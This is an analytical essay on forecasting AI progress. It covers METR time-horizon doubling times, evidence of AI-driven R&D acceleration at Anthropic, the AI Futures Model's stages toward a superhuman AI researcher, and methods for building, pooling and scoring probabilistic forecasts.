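| January 2026 table, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 table, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 table, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

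The 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is longer than the shortest January estimate but much shorter than the long-run one. METR added tasks and corrected its estimates in March, after the January estimates, so the increase from the shortest one doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra, shows how much the choice of doubling time can change a forecast. When she made her forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. If she had used the 89-day doubling time, she would have forecast more than 100 hours by the end of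 the year.

A short window reflects recent changes but has less data. Suppose a new model comes out every three months, the true doubling time is 89 days, and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.4. With two years of models, the 95% range for the doubling time is about 78 to 104 days. With one year, it is about 62 to 155 days. Halving the window makes the error in the slope almost three times as large, because there are fewer models and they are closer together.

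Fitting only recent data is easier to justify when something identifiable changed at the start of that period. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models suggests that such a change happened in 2024. It is harder to justify starting a new trend just because the last two points look high. Lee could not tell in April whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, and METR's David Rein stressed that the chart's measurements were extremely noisy. A forecaster can run the fit from several starting dates and without the newest AI model. If the results change a lot, the forecast should reflect that uncertainty.

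### Different domains, different curves

Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, on this kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

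In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks in areas including science, mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Time horizons grew at rates broadly similar to the seven-month doubling METR had originally found for software, but their lengths differed by more than a factor of 100. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the weaker domain would be almost four years behind despite improving just as fast.

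Cybersecurity capabilities also show signs of rapid growth. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. On the institute's own cyber tasks, the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. However, an overall cyber trend could mostly reflect progress in finding flaws, with much less progress in stealth.

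Growth can accelerate in a combined measure even when it is steady in every domain. Suppose the horizon is nine hours in one domain and triples every year, while in another it is one hour and grows tenfold every year. The average of the two grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster domain makes up a growing share of the average. Todd describes the same effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

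Many domains have too few results for a reliable slope. A forecaster can then combine them with the trend in other domains, giving each a weight of one divided by its squared uncertainty. Suppose three biology results suggest 6 doublings a year, give or take 2, while other domains average 3, with a typical spread of 1. The biology results get a weight of ¼ and the general trend a weight of 1:

(6 × ¼ + 3 × 1) ÷ 1¼ = 3.6 doublings a year

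As more biology results come in, the biology estimate becomes less uncertain and depends less on the general trend. Using the general trend this way only makes sense if similar things drive progress in biology and in general. It would be a poor way to estimate progress at choosing research questions, since METR's best evidence on that skill is a set of grades from its own staff. Benchmark trends may also be a poor guide to real work, since growth at 80% success was much slower in OpenAI's logs.

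### Did progress at Anthropic double?

The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index since October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range is sensible because the statistical interval covers only scatter around the chosen lines, not the chance that two straight lines are the wrong shape or that the index misses something important.

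In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. METR's line gets steeper in October 2025, rising from an implied pace of about 15 points a year to about 29. dprkay suspects that much of the change was a one-off jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, its larger family of models. Anthropic's own figures partly support this, as they put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend and Opus 4.7, released later, only about 1 point above it.

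A jump alone doesn't fit the unreleased models, but according to dprkay, a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Because Anthropic's researchers would have needed time to benefit from Mythos, another version starts the new slope ten weeks after the early Mythos Preview, which makes it 1.69 times as steep.

These slopes lead to quite different forecasts, even though they sound similar. The following table assumes an earlier pace of 15 points a year and uses the rough rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. The rule may not hold for Anthropic's index.

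| Interpretation | Change in slope | Points over the next year | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 1.0 | 15 | 8 times |
| Bottom of METR's interval | 1.5 | 22.5 | 23 times |
| Jump and steeper slope | 1.63 | 24.5 | 30 times |
| The same, after ten weeks | 1.69 | 25.4 | 34 times |
| METR's estimate | 1.9 | 28.5 | 52 times |
| Top of METR's interval | 2.8 | 42 | 340 times |

The fitted slope also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the trend was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two trends can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos ones. Opus may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case its steeper slope is temporary.

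The chart also has less independent data than it seems to. Two of the unreleased points share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they provide little evidence about the pace of improvement from one generation to the next.

The earlier trend is uncertain too. Infobae reports that METR warned Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 20 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast. Part of the increase might then be Anthropic catching up with its normal pace.

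### What caused it

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration now comes from Anthropic using AI in its research. Taken literally, that means AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

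Other causes are hard to rule out from the public version. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

Higher spending is another possible cause, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out. Anthropic could have spent more on experiments, data, staff or running AI agents. If index points rise with the logarithm of spending, spending that used to triple every year would have to grow eightfold every year to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

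Spending on agents also overlaps with METR's explanation, because a company that runs ten times as many agents is both using more AI and spending more money. The distinction matters for a forecast because better agents could keep speeding up research, but a company can't increase its budget indefinitely. OpenAI says that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, up 62% in a month. Another year at that rate would bring the figure to almost $800,000 a day. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes, spending would reach the same level only about five months later. Unless AI gets much cheaper, any acceleration that depends on this growth in spending will probably fade.

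Outsiders can't settle how much each cause contributed. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the index. That may be true, but METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers are unsure how to combine it.

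Progress on Anthropic's index has probably accelerated, since even the bottom of METR's interval for the speedup is well above 1 and dprkay's alternatives also give a steeper slope. A lasting doubling of the pace is much less certain. New models should soon help to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend, because paces of 15 and 28.5 points a year would differ by almost seven points after six months. Distinguishing a speedup of 1.63 times from one of 1.9 times will take longer, because the two lines would be only two points apart after six months and four after a year.

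## Forecasting with a distribution over curves

New models will eventually make it clear which of the rival trends at Anthropic is closest to the truth, but some people have to plan before then. The usual approach is to pick the most plausible curve and read a date off it, which is easy to explain and check later. This does no harm when every plausible curve would lead to the same decision, but in AI forecasting the curves often lead to different decisions.

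A single curve doesn't show how likely an unusually early or late date is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland's median date for AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding was mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The median alone doesn't show that he gave a one-in-ten chance of such AI arriving within 18 months.

Giving every threshold its own distribution of dates solves this problem, but the separate distributions don't show how the dates depend on each other. A government may care less about when AI can do a week's work unaided than about how long it will then have before AI can do a month's. A distribution over curves gives forecasts of both the date and the gap, since each curve passes through all the thresholds.

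### From priors to a probability

The procedure has six steps:

1. State the event and the deadline. For a harm that needs several abilities, list each one with its level and success rate, as in the break-in example.
2. Give a range of values, with probabilities, to the shape of each curve, its growth rate, the current level and the real-world gap. These starting probabilities are called priors. Fitted trends, testers' confidence intervals and studies of real work supply some of them, and judgment has to supply the rest.
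3. Decide which quantities tend to move together, both within a domain and between domains.
4. Update on data by giving more weight to the combinations that would have made the observed results likely.
5. Draw curves. A computer picks a value for every quantity according to the probabilities, calculates the curve in each domain, and repeats this several thousand times. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation.
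6. In each draw, find the date when the last required ability reaches its level. The share of draws in which this happens before the deadline is the forecast. If there are several routes to the harm, use the date when the earliest route is complete.

Correlation between domains can change the result as much as the growth rates do. Suppose a harm needs three abilities, and each has a 50% chance of being in place by the end of 2028. The chance of having all three by then is 12.5% if the dates are independent, 50% if the abilities always arrive together, and about 28% if each pair of dates has a correlation of 0.6, assuming the dates follow bell curves. Correlation has the opposite effect for a harm that needs only one of the three, lowering the chance from 87.5% if the dates are independent to 50% if the abilities always arrive together.

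A simple way to include correlation is to split each domain's growth rate into a shared part and a domain-specific part. In a draw where companies spend heavily on computing power, for example, the shared part is high and every domain improves faster.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to forecast when AI agents will succeed half the time, in actual jobs, at tasks that take a skilled person 167 hours, or about a working month. The best agent's benchmark horizon is 16 hours. We assign a 60% probability to a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's November estimate, and 40% to 7 months, which is close to METR's original estimate. For the real-world gap, we assign 30% to a factor of 1 (no gap), 40% to a factor of 6 and 30% to a factor of 33. These probabilities are illustrative.

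With a sixfold gap, an agent needs a benchmark horizon of 6 × 167 hours to manage 167 hours at work. So

months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(167 × gap ÷ 16)

If the doubling time and the gap are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the weight of each curve:

| Doubling time | Gap | Weight | Months until the threshold | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | 18% | 12.2 | 18% |
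| 3.6 months | 6 | 24% | 21.5 | 42% |
| 7 months | 1 | 12% | 23.7 | 54% |
| 3.6 months | 33 | 18% | 30.3 | 72% |
| 7 months | 6 | 16% | 41.8 | 88% |
| 7 months | 33 | 12% | 59.0 | 100% |

The median is 23.7 months, where the running total passes 50%, and the chance of reaching the threshold within two years is 54%. Extending METR's newest trend line amounts to choosing the first row, 12.2 months. The most probable curve, at 21.5 months, has a weight of only 24%. A forecaster who reported only that curve would leave out an 18% chance that the threshold is about a year away and a 28% chance that it is more than three years away.

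With only six curves, the forecast jumps at certain dates, such as from 42% for a deadline of 23 months to 54% for a deadline of 24. Including uncertainty about the starting level smooths out these jumps. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true horizon today is between 8.5 and 55 hours. With no gap, the crossing could come after 5.8 to 15.5 months on the fast trend and 11.2 to 30.1 months on the slow trend.

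The next table includes this uncertainty in all six curves. It puts half the probability on each side of 16 hours, following a bell curve in doublings that is wider on the upper side:

| Deadline | Start of exactly 16 hours | Uncertain start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 9% |
| 2 years | 54% | 47% |
| 3 years | 72% | 75% |
| 4 years | 88% | 88% |
| 5 years | 100% | 95% |

The median rises only from 24 to 25 months. But the chance of crossing within a year rises from 0% to 9%, and the chance that crossing takes more than five years is now 5%.

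The shape of the curve also adds uncertainty, especially when the gap is large. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the fast trend would cross after 19.0 months instead of 21.5 with a sixfold gap, and after 25.3 months instead of 30.3 with a 33-fold gap. The gap may also change over time. If a sixfold gap doubled every year, the fast trend would take 30.7 months to cross, because much of the progress on benchmarks would not carry over to the workplace.

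The doubling time and the gap may also be related. Benchmark scores might rise fastest when developers train for whatever a computer can easily mark, which would make large gaps more common on the fast trend. Suppose the weights for the three gaps, from smallest to largest, are 8%, 24% and 28% on the fast trend and 22%, 16% and 2% on the slow trend. The overall probability of each trend and each gap stays the same, as does the 54% chance of crossing within two years. But the chance of crossing in about a year falls from 18% to 8%, and the chance of taking more than four years falls from 12% to 2%.

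### Updating the weights

Suppose that six months later a tester measures the best agent's benchmark horizon at 45 hours, using a method that is typically accurate to within a factor of 1.5. If the horizon started at exactly 16 hours, the fast trend predicts 51 hours and the slow trend predicts 29. The measured result is about 1.7 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, so the fast trend's weight rises from 60% to 72%. The weights for the gap stay the same, because in this example a benchmark result gives no information about success at work.

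A study of real jobs would narrow this forecast more. If it ruled out gaps of 1 and 33, only the curves at 21.5 and 41.8 months would remain. The chance of crossing within two years would rise only from 54% to 60%, but the forecaster could stop preparing for a crossing in 12 months or in 59.

New data should narrow a distribution on average, but the AI Futures Project notes that signs of slower progress can widen it by spreading the probability over more years. In the example, the three gaps spread the crossing over 18 months on the fast trend and 35 months on the slow one, so a disappointing benchmark result would make the forecast later and less precise.

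### The time between two thresholds

On the same six curves, agents succeed at half of the tasks that take a working week (40 hours) after 4.8, 9.3, 14.1, 22.9, 27.3 and 44.6 months. Going from a week to a month then takes about two doublings on every curve, whatever the gap, which is 7.4 months on the fast trend and 14.4 on the slow one. The forecaster can therefore be much more confident about this warning time than about the date of either threshold.

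Someone with only the two separate lists of dates would have to guess how they are related. Treating them as independent would imply a 31% chance that agents manage month-long tasks before week-long ones, which is impossible if success falls with task length.

Keeping the curves also makes the earlier threshold useful as a warning. If agents reached it after about five months, only the fast trend with no gap would fit, and they would reach month-long tasks about seven months later. If they took nine months, the slow trend with no gap would fit best, and there would be more than a year to prepare for month-long tasks.

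### Earlier timeline models

Forecasters calculated dates for advanced AI long before useful benchmarks existed. The AI Futures Project traces one approach to people who estimated how many operations the human brain performs per second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and he later revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

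In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like the human brain. She combined better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into a quantity called effective compute. For example, an algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. Her median forecast was 2050 for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

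Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates the requirement in the same way but adds a feedback loop. It splits AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate still more. With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast for AGI was 2040.

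Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Cotra and Davidson had expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing the inputs moved the date by about a decade, which is a good reason to enter them as ranges.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model keeps effective compute and the feedback loop but estimates the requirement from AI performance instead of the human brain. It simulates three stages:

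1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This leads to a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers. The model follows this to superintelligence, which it defines by comparing AI with people on almost every mental task. The gap between the AI and the best people has to be twice the gap between the best people and the median professional.

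Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. But the company has limited computing power for experiments, and new ideas get harder to find. The third stage either takes a few months or stalls until the company gets more computing power, depending on which effects are stronger.

The December 2025 version started from METR's time horizons. The modellers guessed what horizon an automated coder would need, then allowed for slower growth in computing power, help from AI in research, and doublings that get easier over time. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, replacing the last assumption with steady doublings delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With steady doublings at the faster recent pace of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

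The required horizon is similarly uncertain. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. An estimate of the required horizon has to account for the gap between benchmarks and real work, along with everything else about a programmer's job that METR's tasks leave out.

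The speed of the later stages depends mainly on research taste. Suppose coding and computing power stopped improving after the automation of AI research, so that progress came only from better taste. In the model's median case, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research would take 20% longer than the last, so five doublings would take 7.4 times as long as the first. In 17% of simulations, each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. At exactly 70%, five doublings would take 2.8 times as long as the first.

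The simulations that automate coding early also tend to speed up more afterwards. Among those that reach a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder) in 2027, 35% have such rapid doublings, instead of 17%. Separate distributions for the two stages would lose this link. However, part of the link comes from a correlation that the modellers built in, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that correlation is right. He suspects that if coding is automated late, progress afterwards could be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated huge amounts of computing power by then.

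By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the project added two alternatives to the time horizon, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of the uplift method can be calculated by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study that it thought underestimated uplift, the same calculation gives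 33 months.

Uplift is closer than a benchmark horizon to what a forecaster wants to know, and it partly avoids Naam's complaint that forecasts based on benchmark horizons overestimate how well AI performs in real research. But much of the evidence comes from company employees estimating their own speed-up, so uplift estimates could also be too high.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I think this agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he guessed important parameters for all three. The modellers tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

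### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's report on Anthropic is right, AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They updated the model by filtering its simulations, keeping those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. The results for the superhuman AI researcher were:

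| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the automation levels Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered date gets later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the typical simulation that passes the first filter is growing faster than that. After considering all this, everyone on the team thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

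Filtering is a simple form of the updating step, but when the observation is this surprising, the remaining simulations come from the edges of the priors, where the modellers' guesses are based on the least data. Filtering on 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in that figure. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its part would be about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

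Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior chance of such a large speed-up is 4%. METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it is real after the report is then

(0.04 × 0.80) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 25%

If METR were wrong only 1% of the time, the answer would be 77%. So a forecaster who trusted the model completely would need very reliable evidence to change their mind. Suspecting that the model was wrong is more sensible. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons it might be, but reached no firm conclusions. The evidence was also less surprising than the 4% implies. Zvi points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

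In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people still think the most extreme risks are a few years away. It also quotes a sceptic who says METR's public report is "missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions.

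The methods in the table agree fairly well, but that doesn't settle the dispute. Several of them rely on METR's estimates or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either source would shift the results of the methods that use it in the same direction.

### Pooling several people's distributions

A forecaster who has several people's distributions can combine them into a weighted mixture, as the AI Futures Project does with its three methods. Suppose one person's curves give a 54% chance of crossing a threshold within two years and another's give 18%. With equal weights, the mixture gives 36%. To build this mixture, the forecaster draws half of its simulated curves from each person's distribution. Pooling whole curves, rather than the dates for each threshold separately, preserves the relationship between the dates when different thresholds are crossed.

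Averaging the dates can be misleading. If one expert expects the threshold between 2027 and 2029 and another expects it between 2037 and 2039, the average is 2033, a year both consider very unlikely. A mixture keeps the two clusters, which shows that the experts disagree.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. For the 54% and 18% above, it gives 34%, almost the same as the mixture. The methods differ more when someone gives a very low probability. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the mixture gives 25.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. For a serious harm I would use the mixture, because with it one very confident person can't cancel out a well-informed warning.

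Forecasts should be about the same event and assume the same conditions before they are pooled. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for automating every occupation. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as technically possible, so anyone pooling them with ordinary forecasts first has to adjust them for the chance of a slowdown.

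People's forecasts are rarely independent either. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months for coding uplift partly because Lifland and another researcher thought the doubling time was longer than the data implied. Pooling his forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's judgment twice. It helps to ask people for their estimates before they see anyone else's, and to give less total weight to people who rely on the same evidence.

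### False precision and invented priors

The 54% in the worked example is calculated from assumed probabilities, although a figure like this can look like a measurement. It is the 30% chance of no gap, plus the 40% chance of a sixfold gap multiplied by the 60% probability of the fast trend. If the probability of the fast trend were anywhere from 40% to 80%, the result would range from 46% to 62%. The forecaster should probably say "about even" and publish the range. Giving a single date would be even more precise, with less justification.

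The more serious objection is that many of the priors are guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive estimates. Anyone who doubts those estimates has little reason to believe the forecast, however many simulations it uses. But a single curve depends on guesses too. Extending METR's line to predict when AI will be able to do real work assumes, with 100% probability, that there is no gap between performance on METR's tasks and performance on real work. A distribution at least lets critics change the weights and see whether the forecast changes.

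Thousands of curves can share a mistake even when they spread widely. The simulations behind the AI 2027 scenario had a wide spread, but their model implicitly assumed that research wouldn't get harder as it advanced, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder arrived. In the AI Futures Project's new model, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder was about five years later. About two of those years came from giving AI less effect on research before that point.

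Forecasters can allow for such mistakes by using the model for only part of the probability. In August, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In the worked example with an uncertain start, if the forecaster spreads 20% of the probability evenly over the next ten years and uses the model for the rest, the chance of waiting more than five years rises from 5% to 14%.

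### Acting on a wide distribution

A wide distribution is easier to use with a particular decision in mind. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable computer systems, and the danger begins at the threshold in the worked example. The median time to that threshold is 25 months, so a planner who used only that number might think there were seven months to spare. Under the full distribution, with an uncertain start, the group has a 24% chance of finishing too late if it begins today and a 62% chance if it waits a year.

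For people who don't think in distributions, three time frames, each with a probability, may be enough. The example gives a one-in-four chance within 19 months, an even chance within 25 months and a three-in-four chance within three years. Many people would hear "about two years" as a promise and dismiss the forecaster when the date passed.

The strongest argument for keeping the range broad is that informed people who have studied the same evidence still disagree, sometimes by decades, and no forecaster can assume that everyone else is wrong. With a broad range, long projects such as training researchers or founding an institution are still worthwhile, because they have a fair chance of finishing in time.

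Some people accept the broad range but still want most work to focus on early dates. They argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous, that others would have less time to prepare, and that plans made for it would usually stay useful later. This is compatible with a broad distribution, because a planner has to consider how much good the work would do as well as how likely each date is. In the example, the chance of crossing is 24% within 18 months and 76% later. Preparing for the early crossing deserves priority if it would do more than about 3.2 times as much good as preparing for a later one.

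The factor of 3.2 applies if each kind of work helps only in its own case. Work is worth more if it helps in both cases, and less if it is useless outside one narrow window. Zvi similarly rejects both plans that need time beyond 2027 and plans with no fallback if progress is slower.

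## Scoring forecasts and revising the measure

A forecast that gives an event a 54% chance is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Judging it requires a record of many forecasts, or a scoring rule that gives better scores to forecasters who put more probability near the outcome.

### Calibration, coverage and CRPS

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Coverage is the equivalent for ranges, so 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Neither is enough by itself. For example, an interval from one minute to a century would cover almost any time horizon but would be too wide to be useful.

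For yes-or-no questions, the usual scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. For a quantity such as a time horizon, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for every possible threshold at once:

CRPS = ∫(F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

- F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less.
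- y is the actual outcome.
- 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise, which is what F would be for someone who knew the outcome in advance.

Lower is better. Take a forecast that the best 80% horizon will be 2 hours (30%), 3.5 hours (40%) or 6 hours (30%). If the outcome is 3.1 hours, the score has three parts:

| Range of x | Width | F(x) | Perfect F(x) | Squared error × width |
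|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.1 hours | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 3.1 to 3.5 hours | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.196 |
| 3.5 to 6 hours | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.225 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.52** |

If the outcome is 6 hours, the same forecast scores 1.36. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome, so a point forecast of 3.5 hours scores 0.4 and 2.5 for the two outcomes. The point forecast scores slightly better than the distribution when the outcome is close to 3.5 hours, but much worse when it is far away. If the three probabilities are right, the distribution scores 0.84 on average and the point forecast scores 1.2.

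As with fitting curves, time horizons are better scored in doublings than in hours, because otherwise errors on the longest horizons dominate the result.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a hit rate of 85% means nothing unless we know how hard the questions were, so forecasters should be compared on the same questions. It is also useful to compare them with a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. A difference in scores may still be due to luck. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

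### Many points, one test

If someone forecasts a time horizon for every quarter of the next two years, the eight forecasts are not independent, because one mistake about the growth rate affects all of them. If they expect the time horizon to double every seven months and it doubles every four, their forecasts will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after six months, 2.4 after a year and 5.9 after two years. Eight forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

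Results on different benchmarks are also correlated, because one strong new model can raise the record on a dozen of them. A forecaster whose predictions were too low on all twelve may have made a single mistake, underestimating the general pace of progress.

### The panels on time horizons and benchmarks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The results fell in the far right tail of their forecast distributions, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but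 superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. The questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result is only weak evidence about accuracy on AI in particular. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did win gold, so the Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, both very poor.

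The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

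Some of this error came from the trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR originally found. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. But no plausible trend doubles in 18 days, so the 1.5-hour starting point was probably out of date, because METR hadn't yet published its result for the best model. The measure is also somewhat ambiguous, since Naam later gave the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours.

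The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than predicted.

The experts' forecast was too low, but the test is too small to measure by how much. A commenter notes that the set had only 15 problems. The expert median for 2026 therefore amounted to two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, the 95% range for a score of 33% runs from about 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time.

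### A survey that got benchmarks right

Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmarks. For Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the analysts compared the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
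| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

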